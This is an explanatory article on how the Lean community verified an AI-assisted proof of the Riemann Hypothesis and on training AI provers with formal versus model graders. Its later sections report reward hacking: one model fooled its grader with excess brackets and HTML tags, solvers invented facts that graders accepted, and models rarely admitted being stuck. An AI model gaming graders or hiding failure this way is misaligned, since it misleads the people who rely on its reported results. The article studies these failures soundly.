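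Sutherland's con-leche run confirmed all five theorems. Comparator had confirmed the statements and axioms by 22:05 UTC on 20 November but was still running its kernels. The next day, the communities announced that both tools had matched the Riemann Hypothesis theorem to Mathlib's statement.

The five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Sutherland found 15 axioms in the whole environment, all from Lean's core library, so Alpöge's code added none.

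### Which checkers accepted the proof

The table gives Sutherland's results as of 22:05 UTC on 20 November.

| Checker | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, on each compiled module | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| Official kernel, on the export | No verdict yet | Still running |
| nanoda, on the export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, development version, on the export | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
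| Lean4Lean, on each compiled module | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
| con-leche and con-ron, as released with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined | – |

Lean4Lean initially stopped on five modules because their calculations exceeded its step limit, but it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The released versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because it uses a kind of inductive type they did not support, in which a constructor takes a function that returns elements of the type. Con-leche could therefore be used only in a newer version.

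The communities' list from a day later includes the official kernel's acceptance of the export, along with con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers. Con-leche and con-ron are the most valuable of these because, according to the communities, each has a correctness proof. The other checkers protect against faults that those proofs may not cover.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, starting from Alpöge's original archive. By 21 November he had compiled every module, listed the axioms, replayed the modules through the kernel and run nanoda, all without errors. Both he and Sutherland ran their checks using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a version of the system that wrote the proof also helped to test it. Fixed programs determined the results; relying on Claude's judgement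 would have been a serious weakness. Both men published what others need to repeat the runs. Sutherland estimates that anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory and 64 threads can repeat the con-leche check in under four minutes.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge admitted that his Lean code was "full of garbage". According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he said that he should have cleaned it up and that he expected much of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

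Volunteers tried to shorten the Riemann Hypothesis proof by deleting code that the final theorems did not use. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that this removed at most 8% of the code, and that the reduced version never compiled. Almost all of the library was in use, but the final argument made up only 6.6% of it. The rest consisted of tools for that argument, including established theories that Mathlib lacked.

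On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released two versions rewritten by him, his colleagues and Claude. One is meant for reading and has about 300,000 lines. The other is as short as they could make it, at about 76,000 lines. Sernau said he had replaced definitions with their contents to get one long, flat proof, simplified it, and then packed it into definitions again. This exposed repetition that the division into files had hidden. Some parts also needed new mathematical arguments.

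The short version builds from scratch in one to two hours on an ordinary machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 21 hours for the original on a powerful cloud server. It proves the same five theorems from the same three axioms. Rubinstein ran comparator on it with Lean's kernel in two settings and with nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron. The proof passed all six runs, and the whole check took five hours. He ran it without comparator's sandbox because his university's computers do not allow it, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox on.

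The rewriting adds a little to the evidence. If the original had passed checking in error because of some odd feature of its code, the extensive changes would probably have removed that feature. However, the two versions are not independent discoveries, because Claude wrote both and based the second on the first. Several people could read 76,000 lines between them, but according to ITHome, no mathematician had yet read the short version in full when Sernau released it.

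### What was still missing in early December

No complete explanation of the proof had passed independent human review. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), some reports had mentioned a 250,000-page explanation, but Alpöge told his followers on 23 November that the figure was a joke about an unreadable machine-written draft.

Rubinstein has published a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the Riemann Hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers and two other estimates that it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the upper bound to thirteen simpler hypotheses but does not fully prove any of them. A mathematician who works through the whole draft therefore still has to trust Lean for the hardest part of the argument.

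*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation that uses an average of a prime sum at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, but it leaves the essential arithmetic bound unproved. Root.cz describes two longer accounts, one of 1,687 pages and another, by Naskręcki, of 1,155 pages. AI systems did much of the work on both, and nobody has independently reviewed either one in full.

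In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a 940-page manuscript in which the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo attempts a proof by a different, conventional route. Masullo says the manuscript has problems and is far from ready.

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the hypothesis, one of its prize problems, as unsolved on 22 November. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, that at least two years must pass after publication, and that mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. Since no journal had published the proof by early December 2026, the institute cannot consider awarding the prize before December 2028. This delay follows from the institute's rules and is not evidence about whether the proof is correct.

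### Settled, or not yet understood

The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib regard the truth of the hypothesis as settled. They declared "full confidence" in the proof a day after its release. They were vouching for their own software, but they also published the method and let others repeat it. Hindustan Times called their verdict as close to a confirmation as anyone could offer for now. By 1 December, according to Root.cz, critics had raised points of terminology and technique, but none had documented a serious error.

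Maier notes that new claimed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis appear every year and that almost all are wrong. Experts normally refute them by finding a faulty step. Anyone who doubts Alpöge's theorem now has to doubt Mathlib's formal statement, Lean's logic, or a whole group of checkers at once instead.

Others, including Alpöge himself, care more about understanding the argument. He wrote that he was presenting a complete proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and that he intended to understand it and write it up properly. Rubinstein and Holtz started on that work within days. All three want to know why the theorem is true, which they cannot learn from a list of accepted proof terms. None of them suggests that the theorem may be false.

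A wider version of this concern predates the proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) responded in October to calls to put all of mathematics into Lean as quickly as possible. They welcome a large, coordinated effort and are optimistic about what AI can contribute. But they think formalising everything in a hurry would at best waste resources, and would more likely do lasting damage.

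On 29 November Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to the zeta functions of certain other number systems, before any complete and independently reviewed account of the original proof existed. This complicates the argument that understanding a proof matters because it lets mathematicians reuse its methods. Axiom's version relies on three extra axioms that represent published theorems. Root.cz reports that an outside check confirmed the build, but that someone still has to verify that the axioms match those theorems. Until then, the extension is less certain than the original, which needs no extra axioms.

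### Fermat's Last Theorem and other known results

The Lean code was the only evidence for the Riemann Hypothesis. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem was nearly as long, at 13 million lines, but Wiles had already proved that theorem in 1995, and experts had accepted his proof. If someone had found a gap in Claude's Lean version, the theorem would still have been true.

For the same reason, the Fermat proof was a weak test of the checkers. A program that accepted every file would have accepted this one too. The proof was a better test of whether Claude could organise a long argument and whether people could process the result. Buzzard recalls in the Xena post that Anthropic asked him to look at the code. He put it in a sandbox on his own computer, which quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could make no claims until he had seen the code compile, and the company gave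 him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

He also uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a short statement can go wrong. In his two-line Lean version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are in ℕ and n is at least 3. This is false because ℕ includes 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The definition still compiles, but no correct proof of it can exist.

An expert can easily check a statement of this length, but some are far longer. Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system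 was able to prove it.

That reasoning works because mathematicians already know the list is complete. A mistake in one definition would usually make the formal statement false, and the proof would fail. The reasoning is much weaker for an open problem, where a mistake might turn a hard question into an easy one. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. If a machine proved the statement, experts would first have to read those lines. Mathlib already had everything needed to state the Riemann Hypothesis.

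Machine-written Lean can also be much longer than the text it formalises. In November, Axiom formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry. According to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, about 7,654 pages became some 16 million lines. That is roughly 2,100 lines per page, far more than Polu and Sutskever's estimate that Lean takes one to three times the length of the original. Background material may explain part of the difference, but Sernau's short version suggests that much of this kind of code is avoidable.

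### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI system. According to the Xena post, about 45% of them include some Lean code, although its later count of 290 formalised results would be 40%. Readers of the other papers have only the prose argument.

Lean code attached to a paper does not necessarily prove the paper's main result. In about 38 of the 290 cases, the code does not state that result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI described the files as Lean code that goes with the papers and never claimed that they prove the main results. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI released the collection before some of the formalisations were complete.

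That leaves about 250 papers, or 35% of the total, whose code at least appears to state the main theorem. For many of them, nobody had systematically asked all four of Buzzard's questions by mid-November, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures. Dozens of volunteers made it possible to answer all four questions about the Riemann Hypothesis proof within a day, but few of the 722 papers are likely to attract that much help.

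Three papers in OpenAI's collection have already been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. The formalised papers are probably more reliable, since the kernel would normally reject a formal proof with a wrong sign. But the retractions are weak evidence for this. Between 55% and 60% of the papers had no Lean code, so three papers chosen at random would all lack it about one time in five. The evidence is weaker still if the same mistake affected all three, because they then count as a single case.

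## Why the verdict does not depend on what people believe

When Lean's kernel checks a proof, nobody's opinion of the theorem enters the calculation. Some developers of AI provers conclude that training on the kernel's verdicts can take a model beyond what people have already written. Hubert and colleagues, for example, contrast AlphaProof's "grounded experience" in Lean with the reliance of other AI systems on human data. The argument runs as follows:

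1. The kernel computes its verdict from fixed rules, a formal statement, a proof term, and the earlier definitions and theorems that these cite. Human opinion is not an input.
2. The rules are sound, and the program applies them correctly.
3. Rewarding accepted proofs therefore means rewarding valid derivations.
4. A search can find derivations that no person has written down.
5. So training on this reward can take a model past what its human training text contains.

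### Imitation, ratings and graders

A language model trained only to predict text learns what people tend to write, including their shared mistakes. Most experts believed a famous conjecture of Erdős until an AI system disproved it in May 2026, so a model that imitated their writing well would have repeated the error.

If people rate a model's proofs, the model earns its reward by convincing them. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, Melanie Matchett Wood says she expects it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

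A model grader is a language model that scores proofs in place of a person. This is cheaper, but the reward then depends on what convinces the grader. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of graders on university mathematics, describes two cases in which solvers were told to prove a false statement. The first was an "if and only if" claim about minimum spanning trees, the lowest-weight networks that connect a set of points, and it fails in one direction. Some solvers gave a counterexample, and graders marked them down for not following instructions. In the second case, solvers invented algebraic facts to force the conclusion, and nearly every leading grader gave them 0.9 out of 1. Two cases do not give an error rate. In Lean both outcomes would be reversed, because the kernel accepts a proof of the negation and no valid proof of the false statement exists.

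Kevin Buzzard describes an example in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. He had language models write an exposition of a topic in algebra and gave it to Logos, whose tool was meant to translate it into Lean. Logos reported that one claim was false and gave an explicit counterexample. Buzzard had missed the mistake when he read the text.

AI systems can write correct proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad without formal checking. At the 2025 contest, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language, which people then graded. Harmonic, which relies on Lean, also won gold, according to the Simons Foundation. Experts can grade six problems by hand, but they can't supply the millions of verdicts that a training run may need.

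### How often graders are wrong

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 judges with Olympiad experience mark 5,062 machine-written proofs as correct or incorrect. When two judges marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

```
(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,   so   p ≈ 5%
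```

Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Judges who overlook the same error would agree, so the true error rate could be higher than 5%.

GPT-5 agreed with the human marks on 89.3% of a test set. Since about 5% of the marks are wrong, this implies an error rate of roughly 6% for GPT-5, again assuming independent mistakes. Some other models did far worse. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, below the 64% it would have scored by rejecting every proof.

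When most attempts are wrong, a grader with a 6% error rate can reward more invalid proofs than valid ones. Suppose a model attempts a hard theorem 1,000 times and 50 of its proofs are valid. A grader that misjudges 6% of the valid proofs and 6% of the invalid ones accepts 47 valid proofs and 57 invalid ones. The 6% is GPT-5's overall error rate, so its error rate on invalid proofs alone could be higher or lower.

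Models are also poor judges of their own work. OpenAI's o3 judged 83.1% of the test proofs correctly but only 76.9% of its own, and three of the four models in this comparison did worse on their own proofs than on other models' proofs. Checking only the final answer avoids the need for a grader but misses bad reasoning. The final answers from o3 were about as accurate as those of the best models, but only 59.5% of its answers came with a correct proof.

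Partial marks are harder to get right. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes ProofGrader, a system based on o3 that marks proofs out of 7. Its marks were more than a point too high in 10.8% of cases and more than a point too low in 12.2%. It often treated a false central claim as a missing justification and gave partial credit for an argument that had failed. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to six American Olympiad problems. Two experts gave the same mark to 58% of the 48 altered solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. None of the 20 models tested matched this level of agreement.

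In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a language model often found real mistakes but penalised them more harshly than the teaching assistants did. When the teaching assistants disagreed with each other, one of them had often missed an error.

Training a model on a grader's scores makes the grader's lenient mistakes more common, because the model learns to produce whatever triggers them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small language model graded answers to school mathematics problems and was given the correct answer each time. The grader's scores rose sharply during training, but the trained model's accuracy on test problems peaked early. The trained model had learned to fool the grader with excessive brackets and HTML tags. Two methods of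 restraining the training prevented most of this, and a larger grader would probably be harder to fool.

Graders of formal proofs have limits too. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests them on 250 pairs of proofs, concludes that formal verification must remain the "ultimate arbiter". *LeanSide* (2026) instead translated 137 informal student proofs into Lean and checked the results. It rarely passed a flawed proof, but it marked 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and another four as incomplete.

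### What people still choose

A verdict can be free of human opinion and still be wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a program checked only the end of each answer. Every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so a model could copy the hint and get the same reward as for a correct answer. The program's verdicts, like those of Lean's kernel, did not depend on anyone's opinion. The argument for training on Lean's verdicts therefore also requires that Lean's rules be sound and its checker correct. The comparison with set theory is good evidence that the rules are sound, but the bugs of summer 2026 show that the checker can fail.

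People also make several choices before the kernel runs:

| Choice | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Axioms | Whether accepted statements are true |
| Definitions and the wording of the theorem | What an accepted statement means |
| Problems to attempt | What gets asked |
| Training text and computing time | What gets found |

Of these choices, only a bad axiom can make a correct kernel accept a false statement. A wrong definition changes only what the statement means.

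The choice of problems cannot affect whether a proof is valid, but it affects what a model learns and what mathematicians discover. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, warns that research questions may gain priority because they suit automated methods, regardless of how significant experts think they are.

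### A conjecture that most experts believed

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c, which is only slightly more than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0 the number of pairs eventually stays below n^(1+ε). He offered $500 for a proof or disproof. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture.

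Erdős's construction uses the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Dividing one such number by another can give a number of length 1, such as (3 + 4i)/5, and adding this quotient to any point moves the point exactly one unit. To get more of these moves, Erdős had to allow more primes in the denominators. That requires a finer grid, and the number of points then grows much faster than the number of moves.

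OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and used a sequence of increasingly large number systems instead. As the systems grow, a single prime splits into more factors, which combine to give new moves. Alon and colleagues give a simplified version that needs only the prime 101. The numbers of points and moves both grow exponentially with the size of the system, so there are at least nᵋ moves for some fixed ε. In the simplified version, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is still enough to refute the conjecture.

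Timothy Gowers writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, thinks most people had tried to prove it because Erdős always said he believed it. But according to Arul Shankar, a significant majority of the model's recorded reasoning went into attempts to build a counterexample.

Formal verification took two steps. On 28 May, Logical Intelligence announced in *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) that it had verified the result in Lean. Buzzard looked at the code and found that it proved only that the counterexample follows from a deep theorem of number theory, whose proof takes over 100 pages. Anyone relying on the code therefore also had to trust that theorem. Jason Rute wrote in the *Zulip Chat Archive* that every additional axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

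The complete version came on 26 June. Boris Alexeev, by then at OpenAI, had guided the company's Sol model to a proof that assumed only the usual axioms of mathematics. According to the Xena Project, Sol wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks. The public repository, plby's *Erdos90*, also contains a version prepared for Lean's benchmark.

The benchmark's Lean statement, *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, specifies ordinary straight-line distance. Mathlib's default distance between pairs of real numbers is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, which would make the theorem trivial. If half the points were at x = 0 and half at x = 1, with all heights between 0 and 1, every point in one half would be at distance 1 from every point in the other.

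The case supports the claim that a search can find a derivation nobody has written, even when experts expect the opposite result. It is much weaker evidence for training on Lean's verdicts. The model wrote its proof in ordinary mathematical language, and Alon and colleagues do not mention any training with Lean. Experts had also accepted the result before any complete Lean proof existed. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check it, writes that he was soon convinced. People can therefore abandon a false belief when shown a short, clear argument. Victor Wang thinks a longer argument might have been harder to verify, because people would have been less willing to check the details.

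Another counterexample, in July 2026, depended more on Lean. Buzzard received a 12-page AI-written solution to a 60-year-old question posed by Alexander Grothendieck and replied that he did not read informal mathematics written by AI. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line Lean file. In under five minutes he confirmed that the file compiled and that its main theorem used only concepts from Mathlib and stated the claimed result.

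### When to doubt a surprising verdict

In the same month, the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed both the official kernel and an outdated nanoda. Most mathematicians believe the conjecture is true, and here that was a good reason to suspect the checkers.

Bayes' theorem shows when such a belief should count. Let G be the chance that someone would produce an accepted proof if the claim is true, and F the chance that someone would produce one if the claim is false. Then

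```
odds after acceptance  =  odds before  ×  G / F
```

With invented numbers, the two cases might look like this:

| | Erdős conjecture is false | Collatz conjecture is false |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 10% | 1% |
| G | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| F | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Probability after | 99.9% | 0.1% |

For the Erdős conjecture, F is small because experts had both read the argument and run a checker. The Lean proof alone would justify a larger F, since the kernel still had the nested-types bug in June. For Collatz, F is large because people were using AI to find kernel bugs at the time.

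If F were also 1 in 100 for the Erdős conjecture, G/F would be 1, and acceptance would leave the probability at 10%. Prior belief therefore matters most when a false acceptance is about as likely as a genuine proof. More checking reduces F. If a Collatz disproof passed several repaired and independent checkers and F fell to 1 in 10 million, its probability would rise to about 99%, even for someone who started at 1%.

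For some surprising results, F is almost zero from the start. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about polynomials, and that several independent mathematicians verified it. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* says the check was quick and straightforward once the example was known, so prior belief hardly matters.

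A training program does not consider whether people believe a statement, so it rewards a proof that exploits a bug in the checker as much as a real discovery. Ignoring human belief removes a bias, but widespread disbelief can be a sign that the checker has accepted a bad proof. A laboratory can still use that sign by sending any accepted proof of a widely disbelieved statement to a second checker before the model trains on it.

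### New ability or better selection

Even a perfect reward can reinforce only the attempts a model makes, and human text largely determines what it tries. AlphaProof, for example, learned from ordinary text and Mathlib's proofs before it attempted proofs of its own.

Many training runs also use only theorems that the model can already prove some of the time. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) kept theorems that its model had proved in 2 to 16 of 32 attempts, and *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) kept those proved in 1 to 4 of 8. Such training may only make the model more likely to produce proofs it could already find by luck, an effect called distribution sharpening. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) aims to make GRPO do more than this.

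Single-attempt scores cannot distinguish the two explanations. Suppose training raises a model's chance of proving a theorem from 1% to 50% per attempt. Its single-attempt score improves greatly, but the old model would almost certainly have proved the theorem too if given 1,000 attempts. A better test is to give the old model far more attempts and check whether there are theorems that only the new one can prove.

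AlphaProof offers some evidence, though not from a controlled test. For the most difficult problems, Hubert and colleagues trained it further on variants of each one, and it then solved the hardest problem at the 2024 Olympiad. That training used far more computation than an ordinary search, so a longer search without the extra training might also have found the proof.

The distinction is partly one of degree. If a proof needs five steps and the model chooses each one correctly 10% of the time, it finds the whole proof about once in 100,000 attempts. If training on easier theorems raises each chance to 80%, it succeeds about once in three attempts. Training has then made a proof that was practically out of reach easy to find, even though none of the steps is new to the model.

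Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For the Erdős counterexample, he proposes three:

- look for a counterexample
- generalise the best known construction
- use number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes small

An expert might need a few more, but Gowers guesses the full list would be fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a closely related Erdős conjecture would need a much longer one. Wood believes the right group of mathematicians would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for it as they later spent studying the model's solution. But without the model's proof, they would have had no particular reason to look.

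On this evidence, the model combined known ideas in a way that nobody had written down. That is enough to conclude that a model can go beyond its training text, if this means finding new proofs, but it is little evidence that a model can form ideas deeply different from those in the text. The Riemann Hypothesis proof may be a better example, but nobody can judge how many hints it would need until someone has explained the whole argument.

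### Beyond formal mathematics

Lean can check only claims that people can state formally. A theorem about a mathematical model of a bridge, for example, doesn't show that the model matches the bridge.

Even within mathematics, a proof's acceptance does not measure its importance or the understanding it provides. Bloom asks whether any given AI-generated proof has taught mathematicians something new about the problem. His answer for the Erdős counterexample is a "moderated yes". The counterexample showed that number theory has more to offer geometry than people had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

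Whether training on formal proofs improves a model's reasoning elsewhere is a separate question. *Let's Reason Formally*, a 2025 paper that Kim and Yun cite, claims that combining formal and ordinary reasoning improves a model's mathematical ability. But improvement in mathematics would not show that the model had become more truthful about medicine or politics. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* calls it an assumption that theorem-proving skills extend to general reasoning. The test scores of AlphaProof, DeepSeek-Prover and later provers do not settle the question because they measure only success on formal theorems.

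This reward alone is also unlikely to make models more honest. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found that the model admitted it could not solve the problem in only 114. Training on accepted proofs does not correct this, because a model that admits it is stuck receives no more reward than one that submits an invalid proof. To test for a wider effect, researchers could train two copies of a model with the same amount of computation, only one of them on Lean's verdicts, and compare their answers to questions outside mathematics.
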